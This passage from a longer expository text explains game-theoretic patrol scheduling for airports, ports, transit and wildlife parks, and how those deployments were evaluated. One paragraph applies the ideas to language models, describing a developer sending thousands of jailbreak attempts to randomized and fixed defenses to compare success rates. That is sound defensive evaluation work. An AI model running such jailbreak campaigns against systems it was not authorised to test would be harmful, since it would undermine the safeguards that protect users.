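Suppose the patrol splits its time evenly between the two terminals. The attacker then expects 5 from the first and 2.5 from the second. With λ = 0.5, the weights are exp(2.5) = 12.18 and exp(1.25) = 3.49, so he attacks the first terminal with probability 12.18/15.67, or about 78 percent. Other values of λ give:

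| λ | Attacks on the first terminal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1.5 | 98% |
| 4 | over 99.9% |

These figures depend on the units of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value that suits one port's payoff table may not suit another's.

The best patrol plan also changes when the attacker is imperfect. The defender should cover the first terminal two thirds of the time against a perfect attacker, but about 71 percent of the time against an attacker with λ = 0.5. The extra coverage makes the second terminal slightly more attractive, but the imperfect attacker will not take full advantage of that, and the coverage helps whenever he still goes to the first terminal. The table shows the defender's average loss under three plans.

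| Coverage of first terminal | Loss to attacker with λ = 0.5 | Loss to perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.44 | 5 |
| 66.7% | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 71.2% | 3.28 | 3.56 |

The plan designed for the imperfect attacker gains 0.05 if the model is right and loses 0.23 if the attacker is perfect. In this zero-sum game, the two-thirds plan limits the loss to 3.33 whatever the attacker does. A defender who uses quantal response gives up that guarantee for a better average, and whether this is wise depends on how well she knows λ.

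The Coast Guard had no way to measure λ directly. An and colleagues computed attackers' choices for Boston's payoffs and found that an attacker with λ = 4 concentrated almost entirely on one target, while one with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour suggested considering a broad range, so the researchers treated everything from 0.5 to 4 as plausible. They found that planning for λ = 1.5 gave the defender the best average result against attackers across that range. This is a reasonable way to choose a value that can't be measured, but it rests on simulation and expert judgement rather than on a record of what attackers had done. The case for using the quantal response model itself came partly from online games in which people played the attacker.

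The new attacker model also needed a new algorithm. The defender's payoff is now an average over all targets, weighted by the probabilities qᵢ, and each qᵢ is a ratio of exponentials, which DOBSS cannot handle. An and colleagues use PASAQ, which turns the search for the best plan into a series of yes-or-no questions.

The defender's expected payoff from a plan x can be written as a fraction N(x)/D(x), where D(x) is always positive. PASAQ picks a trial value r and asks whether any plan achieves at least r. This is the same as asking whether some plan makes

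rD(x) − N(x)

zero or less, and that expression has no fraction in it. If such a plan exists, the best payoff is at least r, and otherwise it is below r. The next trial value is halfway along the remaining interval. In the simulations for Boston, the defender's payoffs lay between −10 and 5, so at most 11 questions would be enough to find the best payoff to within 0.01.

Each question still involves curves. PASAQ approximates them with short straight segments so that a standard mixed-integer linear programming solver can answer the question. Using more segments makes the answer more accurate but slower to compute.

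PROTECT's attacker otherwise resembles ARMOR's. He watches the patrols long enough to learn the probabilities and then attacks one target. An and colleagues leave real-time surveillance and coordinated attacks to future versions, so the model does not cover an attacker who can see where the boat is that afternoon.

### PAWS and the poachers

Poachers attack often and leave evidence, such as wire snares, that rangers may find without ever meeting the poachers. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses this evidence to plan foot patrols.

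*PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeated game. Rangers patrol for a period, such as three months, and record the snares, camps and animal tracks they find. Planners then add these records to the data and solve a new game for the next period. Each period is still a Stackelberg game, in which the poacher knows how likely rangers are to visit each part of the forest and picks one square kilometre for his snares.

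The first version was tested for three days in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda in spring 2014, and in a forest in Malaysia that November. It treated the map as a flat grid. In Uganda, it suggested a route across a body of water, which the rangers walked around. In Malaysia, its route led north over ground so steep that the rangers there went northwest instead.

The researchers redesigned the program to account for terrain. They kept the one-kilometre squares as targets but divided each into pieces 50 metres across, which they used to map a network of routes through the forest. The routes follow ridgelines, streams and earlier patrol tracks, where animals, poachers and rangers all prefer to move. The program measures distance by effort, so on gentle slopes a kilometre of climbing counts as eight extra kilometres on the flat. It excludes slopes steeper than 30 degrees.

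A patrol is a walk on this map that begins and ends at the base camp and is limited to the equivalent of about 10 kilometres a day on flat ground. A square counts as protected if the route passes through enough of it, for instance the parts that hold half its animals.

As with the air marshals' tours, not every set of coverages can be achieved with real walks. Fang and colleagues give an example with four squares and three possible routes. Each route protects the base camp's square and one other, so the base square's coverage must be at least as large as the other three coverages combined. A plan with 80 percent at the base and 20, 50 and 50 percent elsewhere is impossible because the other three add up to 120 percent.

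A forest has too many possible patrol routes to check each one, and the Malaysian case has roughly a trillion. PAWS first computes the best coverage as if rangers could appear anywhere, then tests whether a mix of routes can deliver it. If not, the test produces a constraint like the one in the four-square example, and the program adds it and solves the game again. It repeats this until a mix of routes can deliver the coverage.

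Payoffs in PAWS depend mainly on animal density, which nobody knows exactly and which changes with the seasons. The program therefore uses a range of possible payoffs for each square, with narrower ranges where rangers have patrolled more. It then looks for the plan with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most a plan could fall short of the best plan for the true payoffs.

This helps in the earlier example, where experts valued the second terminal at 5 but it was really worth 8. By trusting the experts, the defender lost 0.89 more than she had to. If she instead allows for any value from 5 to 8 and covers the first terminal 62 percent of the time, she loses at most 0.52 more than she has to, whatever the true value in that range.

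The poacher in PAWS follows a variant of quantal response called SUQR, for subjective utility quantal response. It replaces λUᵢ in the formula with a weighted sum of the coverage of square i, the poacher's reward there if he succeeds, and his penalty if rangers stop him. SUQR gives coverage its own weight, whereas in the ordinary model the payoffs alone determine how much a change in coverage matters to the attacker. SUQR can therefore describe poachers who fear rangers more, or less, than expected payoff would suggest. Because there are many past attacks, the weights can be learned from data.

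The result is a set of routes with probabilities, about 12 on average once the very unlikely ones are removed. A human planner sees the likelier routes on a map, with the length and difficulty of each and the chance of finding animals or signs of people, and uses them to plan the patrol. A team of three to seven people then goes out for four or five days. The planner has more discretion than an officer at Los Angeles, who receives a schedule the computer has already selected at random. If planners consistently favour the most likely or the easiest routes, the patrols will be less random than the computed mix.

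Fang and colleagues knew that convenience could make patrols predictable. Rangers prefer familiar routes because they know the obstacles and where to refill their water, but poachers would soon notice if rangers never went anywhere else. One version of the program lets the planner set how often a patrol should go into new territory, for instance 30 percent of the time, give or take 5 percent.

### From solving a game to predicting poaching

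By 2020 the part of PAWS closest to wide release was a prediction tool. Mongabay, a conservation news site, reported that year that developers had built PAWS into the latest update of SMART, a program that rangers in more than 800 protected areas already used to record their patrols. PAWS maps where poaching is most likely, based on past finds, such as snares, campfires and cut trees, and on the slope of the land, the distance to the park boundary and the distribution of animals.

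The 2017 version also used statistical models to estimate where animals and people were, but it used those estimates as inputs to a game. The SMART release gave users the map of predicted risk directly, and a tool to recommend patrols was still in development. The researchers had ridden with rangers in Cambodia and found that the rangers rarely kept to one path, since they followed clues such as trampled grass. An exact route was therefore of little use to them, but good campsites near running water were worth including in the recommendations.

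A risk map does not specify how often rangers should patrol each place. If they always go to the places with the highest predicted risk, a poacher who watches them can learn to avoid those places. The game-solving version addressed this by including the poacher's reaction in the calculation. With a risk map alone, rangers have to randomize their patrols themselves or wait until new records show that the poachers have moved.

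Rangers' patrol records are less complete than they look. Rangers may walk past hidden snares, and when they find one, they may not know whether it has been there for a day or for months. Data from the rainy season may be a poor guide to the dry season. Rangers also record the most about the places they visit most, which is another reason to send some patrols to areas they rarely visit.

Still, with enough patrol records, PAWS's designers can check their model of how poachers behave against what poachers did. This is an advantage over the airport and port systems, whose designers had to ask experts what an attacker would value.

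### The latest accounts of use

Most descriptions of these systems date from the years soon after their introduction. In 2013, An and colleagues wrote that ARMOR had been in use since 2007 and IRIS since 2009, and that GUARDS was still being evaluated. They also reported that the Coast Guard was testing PROTECT in New York, although Tambe, Jain and colleagues (2012) had already described it as in use there. In 2017, Fang and colleagues reported regular PAWS patrols in Malaysia and plans for a company named Armorway to take over expanding and maintaining the software. Mongabay's article on the SMART release is from 2020.

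These accounts describe the design of each system at the time, including what its designers assumed about the attacker. They can't show whether an agency was still running its program in 2025 or 2026, or whether it had changed the model in the meantime. The PAWS entry below refers to the version that Fang and colleagues describe.

| System | What the attacker knows | Number of attempts | How he chooses | Source of payoffs |
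|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Checkpoint or dog-team probabilities, but not the draw | One per game, by an attacker of unknown type | Always the best target for his type | Confidential formulae from security experts |
| IRIS | Probability of a marshal on each flight | One per game | Always the best flight | Ratings of flight attributes, combined by a confidential method |
| GUARDS | Probabilities of the security activities | One per game | Always the best attack | Knowledge of security experts |
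| PROTECT | Patrol probabilities, but not the day's patrol | One per game | Quantal response with λ = 1.5 | Risk analysts under contract; zero-sum |
| PAWS | Probability of a patrol in each square | One square per game, with a new game every few months | SUQR, with weights that can come from data | Estimated animal density, as a range; zero-sum |

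## What the deployments showed

The most direct test of a patrol program would be to switch it on and off on different days and compare the number of attacks. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, call this impractical at best and unethical at worst. It would also reveal very little at an airport, where attacks are rare. Suppose terrorists would attack once every twenty years on average, and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of five years without an attack is about 78 percent under the old schedule and 88 percent under the new one, so five such years would hardly help the police decide which schedule is better. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because that would require counting the attacks that people planned and then dropped.

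The paper, subtitled *Is There a Chink in your ARMOR?*, lists six kinds of test that evaluators can use instead: mathematical analysis, computer simulation, laboratory studies with human subjects, observation of the system in normal use, staged tests with real staff, and expert opinion. It rates specific tests for accuracy and cost, and notes which quantities each can estimate, such as attacks prevented, attacks deterred or the cost of planning an attack.

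The accuracy ratings depend heavily on precision and repeatability, so game-theoretic analysis gets "high" and a mock attack by security staff gets "low". A calculation gives the same answer every time, but that answer applies to an attacker who behaves as the model assumes. A mock attack tests the real defenses, but it is expensive, hard to repeat, and may not be typical.

The evidence for ARMOR comes from calculations, laboratory studies, some arrest records and expert opinion, but not from a staged test. Taylor and colleagues find strong evidence for preferring ARMOR to hand-made or uniformly random schedules. Tambe, one of the paper's four authors, helped design ARMOR, so this is the designers' own assessment. Most of the published evidence on these systems also comes from their designers.

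### Calculations and laboratory games

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's weighted random schedule with a uniform one, which gives every option the same probability. The simulated attacker knows the probabilities and responds optimally, and the score is the police's expected payoff. With one checkpoint and a 10 to 90 split between two types of attacker, ARMOR's schedule scored −1.72 and the uniform one −2.112. ARMOR also scored higher at all the other splits. With two or three checkpoints, the second type of attacker preferred not to attack, so the two schedules scored the same when he was the only type.

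The gap was wider for dog teams. On the Friday of the test week, six teams placed uniformly at random scored −1.47. ARMOR's schedules scored 1.37 with three teams, 3.50 with five and 4.50 with six. On these figures, weighting the random placement improved the airport's score more than doubling the number of teams did.

However, the scores are calculated using the model they are supposed to test. ARMOR computes the schedule with the highest expected payoff against this attacker, given these payoffs, so no other schedule could have scored higher. The police can still use the size of the gap to judge how much the weighting matters if the model is right, but not to judge whether the model is right.

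Varying the assumptions is a partial remedy. Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks. The schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed slightly. They also tested attackers who break ties at random or against the defender, instead of in the defender's favour. This made little difference on average over 161 trials, so the optimistic tie-breaking rule seems harmless at the airport. But they warn that such models can be quite sensitive to errors in the payoffs, and that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily.

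An and colleagues simulated boat crews who made errors in carrying out their patrols. With these errors, PROTECT's plan did better than a plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker, whatever the value of λ, and its lead grew as the crews made more errors. The plan for the perfectly rational attacker leaves several targets tied for the defender's worst payoff. An error at any of these targets lowers that payoff, and because there are several, an error at one of them is likely.

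A figure for PAWS has the same weakness as ARMOR's scores. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) report that patrols planned to avoid uncertain predictions increase the detection of snares by 30 percent on average. They calculated this figure by scoring two sets of patrol plans, not by counting snares that rangers found. The scoring formula penalizes uncertainty, and one of the sets had been computed to maximize that score.

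Laboratory games don't assume a perfect attacker. Taylor and colleagues describe experiments in which people played a game called "pirates and treasure", modelled on an attack on an airport terminal. The players knew the payoffs, and the researchers paid them according to how well they did. Some players learned the pirates' guarding strategy exactly, some learned part of it, and some learned none of it. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform ones in every condition, often by a large margin.

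The results with paid volunteers are better evidence than the calculations, since the players could behave in ways the model does not predict. Schedules designed to exploit common human mistakes did even better against some players, which suggests that people do not choose targets quite as ARMOR assumes. The volunteers also may not choose like terrorists, who have more time to prepare and far more at stake.

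### Records from the airport and the port

The airport's earlier routine was much easier to predict than choosing sites uniformly at random. The police ran one checkpoint a day, kept it in place all day, and followed a fixed, repeating sequence of sites that took no account of which targets mattered most.

Pita and colleagues published how often the police used each of five checkpoints during the same shift in two different weeks:

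| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 33% | 5% | 33% | 0% | 29% |
| Week 2 | 19% | 24% | 24% | 14% | 19% |

The percentages fit 21 placements a week. Someone who watched only in the first week would have seen no checkpoint at site 4 and might have planned on the wrong assumption that there would never be one. So the police had stopped using the old sequence, but a usage table does not record how attackers responded.

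Arrests are slightly more direct evidence of whether the deployment worked. In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints and made five arrests. In one stop they found 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Taylor and colleagues call the record encouraging but not conclusive, and say the checkpoints seem to be catching potential attackers at a high rate.

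That last claim goes too far. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many armed drivers got through, which nobody knows, and the list of stops does not show that any of these drivers intended an attack. The police had also received a larger security budget. They ran several checkpoints at once and moved them during the day, so they would probably have found more guns even if they had chosen the sites by tossing a coin. Taylor and colleagues propose a fairer test, which would compare the trend in checkpoint arrests with the trend in arrests by other methods, but the airport treats the statistics as sensitive.

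Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police, told a Congressional hearing that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. Israeli transport security specialists judged ARMOR a key part of the airport's defenses. Experts like these would probably notice an obvious flaw, but they cannot measure how much the weighted lottery contributed to security.

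An and colleagues used Coast Guard records from Boston to plot how often boats visited each patrol area on each day of the week, before and after PROTECT. They blurred the vertical axis for security. Before PROTECT, visits peaked on the fifth day and dipped on the second, and the more valuable areas received more visits than the others on some days and fewer on others. Afterwards, the more valuable areas received more visits throughout the week, and the second-day dip, which an attacker could have exploited, disappeared.

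The Coast Guard also set up a team of mock attackers to assess the port from the point of view of someone linked to al-Qaeda. The team judged that deterrence had improved after PROTECT, but the published account gives no figures. There were no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT and some afterwards. Companies in the port remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere, although the number of boats had not increased.

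PROTECT was not the only cause of the improvement, because the mock-attack team had also taught the crews to patrol better. An and colleagues treat the reports of illicit activity as a sign of effectiveness, and they may be right, but the reports could also come from more crime in the harbour or from crews writing more down.

By 2018, Sinha and colleagues were listing PROTECT as deployed in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. Wide adoption suggests that the schedules were workable and that commanders trusted them. It is weak evidence of how attackers reacted, because commanders could not see those reactions.

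### Fare evaders in Los Angeles

*Security Games in the Field* gives two reasons why earlier deployments had no controlled trials. Nobody could run an experiment against real terrorists, and practical constraints hindered head-to-head comparisons. Fare evaders are much easier to test against, because there are a great many of them and ticket inspections identify them.

The transit system in Los Angeles used a patrol scheduler called TRUSTS. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), its first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting officers, who then could not follow them. The researchers rebuilt the scheduler around a Markov decision process, a model that specifies the next action for every situation a patrol might be in. An officer who missed a train could then continue from wherever he was.

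A 21-day test in 2013 compared the new version of TRUSTS with a random scheduler, whose schedules officers supplemented with their knowledge of the current situation. The game-theoretic patrols produced significantly more captures, warnings and recorded violations. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), written from within the project, calls TRUSTS the only one of these systems that researchers had truly evaluated in the field.

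This is the best evidence that game-theoretic schedules outperform a sensible alternative in real use. The inspectors faced real offenders, and the alternative schedules were random and drew on the officers' experience, so they were a tougher comparison than the uniform lottery used for ARMOR.

The trial is weaker evidence about attackers who study the defender. Sinha and colleagues class fare evasion as opportunistic crime, committed by people without detailed plans. Three weeks may also be too short for evaders to learn where inspections had become more likely. If they had learned, the better schedule might have caught fewer of them, because more would have bought tickets or taken another line. A rise in captures therefore suggests that inspectors were going where the evaders were. It does not show whether the schedule would still work once evaders had adjusted, which is the problem Stackelberg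 models are meant to address.

### Snares in Malaysia, Uganda and Cambodia

Wildlife patrols also produce plenty of data. In Malaysia, teams following PAWS routes covered 130 kilometres. Fang and colleagues compare their finds with those of earlier patrols in the same conservation area:

| | All PAWS patrols | PAWS patrols on new ground | Earlier tiger-survey patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 130 km | 20 km | 625 km |
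| Signs of people per km | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Signs of animals per km | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Fang and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, since the earlier patrols were surveying tigers. The column for new ground is more interesting because rangers had never visited these places, so the program could not have sent them back to old finds. But 1.09 signs per kilometre over 20 kilometres is only about 22 signs. Fang and colleagues expected any benefit from randomization to appear in the long term, and these patrols were too few to test that.

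The later trials in Uganda and Cambodia were better designed than an earlier one-month trial in Queen Elizabeth National Park, which had no control group and whose results Xu and colleagues call inconclusive. For the later trials, they chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, used PAWS to sort them into high, medium and low predicted risk, and did not tell the rangers how each area was rated.

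In Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, which covers 5,000 square kilometres, the areas were 2-by-2-kilometre blocks and the trials lasted five months. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, where 72 rangers look after 4,300 square kilometres, the researchers picked five 3-by-3-kilometre blocks at each level of risk and gave the rangers the coordinates of each block's centre. The table shows the number of visited one-kilometre squares where the rangers found signs of poaching.

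| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The differences between risk groups were statistically significant in both parks, although the first Murchison Falls trial would not have been convincing on its own.

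The Srepok results are stronger than the Ugandan ones because of how the rangers divided their patrol effort. At Murchison Falls, they covered about 5 kilometres per square in the high-risk areas and 2.5 in the low-risk ones. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the rangers' intuition agreed with the program, but the extra distance also gave the rangers more chances to find something in the high-risk squares. For every 100 kilometres walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk squares, 10.4 medium-risk squares and 5.2 low-risk squares, so the medium-risk group ranked highest. Counting by distance is a little unfair to the program, because a square with ten snares counts once however long the rangers spend there. In the first Srepok trial, where the rangers travelled by motorbike, the distance per square was similar in all three groups, and they found poaching in 13.5 high-risk squares,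 4.5 medium-risk squares and no low-risk squares per 100 kilometres.

In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than a thousand snares, compared with the two or three hundred they told researchers they normally remove. This is the most striking number in the PAWS record, but also one of the weakest, because it compares one month with a remembered average. Xu and colleagues criticize the earlier Queen Elizabeth trial for a similar comparison, because staffing and other conditions change. Srepok had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016.

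These trials all tested prediction. The researchers chose blocks from a risk map and checked whether the map was right, and at Srepok it clearly was. They did not compare a randomized patrol with a predictable one, or follow the poachers' response over several seasons. The trials support PAWS's forecasts of where snares are, but they did not test its game-theoretic part.

### Deterrence and displacement

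The number of snares rangers find is not a reliable measure of how much patrols reduce poaching. Suppose poachers set 1,000 snares and rangers remove 10 percent of them, or 100. Better patrols might double the share that rangers find and also discourage some poachers. If poachers then set 600 snares, rangers remove 120, which is more than before. If poachers set only 400, rangers remove 80, so the count falls even though the patrols have deterred more poaching.

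*Game Theory on the Ground*, a study of deterrence by Xu, Perrault and colleagues, cites a published estimate that rangers remove 10% of snares. Arrests are rare as well. Over seven years in Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers recorded 89,491 observations. Of these, 2,063 concerned poaching, 111 were direct sightings of poachers, and 54 of the sightings led to arrests or fines. If patrols protect many animals, they must do it mainly by discouraging poachers from setting snares.

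Earlier studies had found little clear evidence of this effect. One study of four protected areas found that extra patrols reduced snaring in only one, and weakly. Another found that signs of poaching fell where rangers had cut back from heavy patrols to light ones. Deterrence could explain the drop, but rangers may also have found less because they patrolled less.

Xu and colleagues deal with this problem by separating current effort from past effort. They divided Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls into one-kilometre squares and used patrol data from 2010 to 2016. For each square i, they calculated

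aᵢ + β · (current effort) + γ · (past effort)

and converted the result into a probability that rangers find poaching there. The term aᵢ represents how attractive the square is to poachers. β captures the fact that rangers who walk further find more. γ measures deterrence, and a negative value means that patrols in one period reduce finds in the next, for the same current effort.

γ came out negative in both parks and over every period they tried. For three-month periods it was −0.162 in Murchison Falls and −0.077 in Queen Elizabeth. In Queen Elizabeth, this means that about 1.4 extra kilometres of patrol in a square lower the odds of finding poaching there in the next three months by about 7 percent. Over yearly periods the effect was larger, at −0.306, or about 26 percent lower odds for a comparable step up in patrolling.

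The researchers then replaced past effort with past finds. Poachers seldom meet rangers, so they may learn about a patrol only when their snares disappear. The coefficient was again negative everywhere, and in six of the eight comparisons it was larger than the one for effort. This fits the idea that poachers react to what they can see, but chance could produce part of the result, because a square with unusually many finds in one period will tend to have fewer in the next even if no poacher changes his plans.

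Finally, Xu and colleagues added finds in the neighbouring squares, which had the opposite sign. More finds nearby in one period went with more poaching in the square in the next, and they conclude that patrols push poachers into adjacent areas. Another explanation is that poaching rises and falls across neighbouring squares together. The model allows for squares that are always attractive to poachers, but not for areas that become attractive for a year.

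The paper gives no margins of error for these coefficients, and the yearly estimate of γ is −0.306 in both parks, a surprisingly exact match for two different places. The consistent sign makes some deterrence likely, but the size of the effect and how much of the poaching moves elsewhere are much less certain.

Whether displacement counts as failure depends on what the defender is responsible for. Taylor and colleagues argue that if ARMOR leads an attacker to strike somewhere else, it has successfully defended Los Angeles airport. A park warden can't take that view of a poacher who moves one kilometre, because the warden also protects the animals there. Xu and colleagues do not think displacement makes patrols futile, but they leave open how many poachers stop hunting in the park.

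Measuring how well a defense works is far easier for a language model than for the Port of Boston, where nobody can stage thousands of attacks to compare patrol schedules. Taylor and colleagues noted that fraud investigators have an advantage over airport police, because fraud is frequent, people can often tell afterwards which alarms were false, and a company can try several detection methods on the same live data. A language-model developer can go further and attack its own system. It can send thousands of jailbreak attempts to one copy with a randomized defense and to another with a fixed one, let an adaptive attacker work on both, and count the successes. If randomization reduced the success rate per attempt from 6 percent to 5 percent, ten thousand attempts on each copy would normally be enough to detect the difference.

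## What the attacker can observe

Anyone who tests a randomized defense has to decide what the simulated attacker knows. He might know that a defense exists, the probabilities it uses, or the result of the random draw in effect when he attacks. Patrol models assume that he knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Security Games with Information Leakage* that all the deployed patrol systems make this assumption.

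Real attackers may differ in how much they know about the patrols. One might strike without watching first, another might watch for a week, and a third might see a patrol car on his way in. Game theorists have studied how each case affects the defender's best plan.

### When nobody may be watching

Watching patrols takes time, and air marshals in plain clothes are hard to watch. If the attacker has not seen the plan, committing to it cannot influence him, and both sides in effect choose at the same time. The usual solution for such a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. In the small Coast Guard game above, the leader gets 4.67 by committing to a lottery, but when both sides move at once it plays a different strategy and gets 3. So a defender who does not know whether anyone is watching seems to need a different plan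 for each case.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2010) proved that in many security games the defender can use the same plan whether or not the attacker can observe it. Every Stackelberg plan is also one she could play in some Nash equilibrium, provided that a guard who can cover a set of targets on one trip can also cover any part of that set.

The Los Angeles airport meets the condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers a single target, and port patrols meet it too. Air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. In an extended version of the paper, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) consider letting a marshal fly one leg as a civilian, but attackers would have to believe that he would not intervene in a hijacking on that leg.

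The proof first shows that, under this condition, the best plan to commit to also minimizes the attacker's best expected payoff. Suppose the attacker expects 5 at his favourite target under one plan, but at most 3 at any target under another. The defender could adopt the second plan and then withdraw guards from that favourite target until attacking it is worth slightly more than 3 to him. He would still attack it, but it would have more coverage than under the first plan, which is better for her, so the first plan was not the best one. This argument requires that she can withdraw a guard from one target without changing the coverage of the others, which the condition guarantees.

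A plan that minimizes the attacker's best payoff is also a Nash plan, because there is some pattern of attacks against which the defender cannot improve on it. In the airport with terminals worth 10 and 5, the plan was to guard them two thirds and one third of the time. Suppose an attacker who has seen nothing strikes the first terminal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. A patrol then saves the same amount on average at either terminal (10 × 1/3 = 5 × 2/3), so the defender has no reason to change her plan.

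Korzhyk and colleagues give an example where the condition fails. One patrol must visit either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Each cell shows the payoff if the target is guarded, then the payoff if it is unguarded.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10, 9 | −2, −3 | 1, 0 |
| Attacker | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. He prefers that target as long as the patrol visits the first pair no more than half the time, so she sends the patrol there exactly half the time and gets a payoff of 9.5. The other half of her patrols guard targets that nobody would attack, and they can't influence an attacker who doesn't see the plan. Without observation, then, the only Nash equilibrium has her always guarding the first pair. He attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

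If the patrol could skip target 1 on some trips, the defender could always guard target 2 and guard target 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker would still be willing to choose target 1, and the defender would get 9.67. By the theorem, this would also be a Nash plan.

Such conflicts seem uncommon when the attacker strikes only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When the condition failed, the Stackelberg plan was generally not a Nash plan in fewer than 6 percent of games, and the share fell to zero as they added more possible schedules. This is reassuring for air marshals, who have many possible tours. The conflict is much more common when the attacker can strike several targets at once.

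The result also applies when the defender doesn't know how likely it is that someone is watching. A plan that is both a Stackelberg plan and a Nash plan remains an equilibrium plan whatever that probability is. But an attacker who has seen nothing might not play his side of an equilibrium, especially since working it out requires knowing the defender's payoffs.

### Attackers who watch for a few days

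An attacker who has watched for a week or two knows more than one who has seen nothing, but doesn't know the exact probabilities. Real observers see a sample of draws and have to estimate the probabilities from it. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security games with limited surveillance*, describe the typical assumption that attackers have perfect surveillance as an important limitation of earlier work.

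In a zero-sum game, the attacker's errors can't hurt a defender who uses the standard plan. At the two-terminal airport, his expected payoff is 3.33 at either terminal, so it doesn't matter which one he wrongly believes is weaker. His errors can hurt her when the two sides' payoffs are not opposites. In the four-target game, the defender sends the patrol to targets 1 and 2 exactly half the time, because any more would lead the attacker to choose target 2. If he watches for ten days and treats the frequencies he sees as the true ones, then about 38 percent of the time he sees the patrol at targets 1 and 2 on six or more days and attacks target 2. This lowers her average payoff from 9.5 to about 5. If she cuts the coverage of targets 1 and 2 to 30 percent, he rarely makes this mistake and her average rises to 8.7.

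People who have seen only a little may also err in a predictable direction. A method called COBRA, which James Pita and colleagues developed, assumes that an attacker starts from the belief that all options are equally likely and moves only part of the way towards the truth. If the true probability of an option is x and there are n options, he believes it to be

α · (1/n) + (1 − α) · x

where α is 1 for someone who has seen nothing and 0 for someone who knows the plan exactly. Psychologists call this kind of error anchoring.

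If α = 0.5 at the two-terminal airport, the defender can cover the first terminal 83 percent of the time. The attacker believes that its coverage is 66.5 percent, so he attacks it and gains only 1.7 on average, half of what he would gain under the standard plan. If he knows the actual coverage, he attacks the second terminal instead and gains 4.15 on average. The defender therefore does worse than under the standard plan if the attacker watches for long enough to learn more than she assumed.

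Korzhyk and colleagues summarize experiments in which people played the attacker after a limited number of observations and could not extend their surveillance. Defender strategies that allowed for anchoring did better than the alternatives. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, by An, Brown and colleagues, studies an attacker for whom watching has a cost and who chooses when to strike.

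### When one guard gives away the others

An attacker can also know more than the patrol model assumes. *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) notes that attackers can often see where the defender is now and work out where she might go next. Even a glimpse of one target can be useful, because an attacker who sees a guard there knows that guard isn't at another target.

In Xu and colleagues' 2015 example, two guards protect four targets in a zero-sum game. The defender gets 1 if the attacker strikes target 1 or 2 while it is guarded and −2 if it is unguarded. For targets 3 and 4 she gets 2 or −1. If nothing leaks, her best coverage is two thirds for each of the first two targets and one third for each of the others, and she expects 0. Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard before he strikes. The result depends on which pairs of targets the lottery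 selects:

| Lottery | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together 2/3 of the time, 3 and 4 together 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.33 |
| All six possible pairs, with suitable weights | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.89 |
| Target 1 always, with target 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −0.33 |

The first two lotteries give every target the same coverage, so they are equally good in the standard model. But under the first, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are unguarded, while under the second he knows only that each is probably unguarded. The third lottery, the best possible one here, always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there.

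Finding the best randomized schedule is much harder when information can leak. The solver has to track how often both targets in each pair are guarded at the same time, and the problem is NP-hard even in the simplest security games with only one leaking target. The defender also has to know which target the attacker can see.

*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) offers a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge. The "curse of correlation" is that a guard's presence in one place changes the odds that other places are guarded. The paper proves that, when all guards are in use, watching any target that is only sometimes guarded reveals something about the others. Standard solvers make this worse by building the lottery from a small number of schedules to save computing time. In one example, two rangers patrol four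 cells in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, and the lottery contains only three schedules. A poacher who looks at one particular cell in the morning can always identify a cell that will be unguarded in the afternoon.

The remedy is to keep each target's coverage the same and choose the most random probability distribution over schedules that provides it. Randomness is measured by *entropy*, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each schedule. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over more schedules. In air marshal games with 100 flights, the standard method used 53 schedules on average, while the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different schedules in 100,000 draws.

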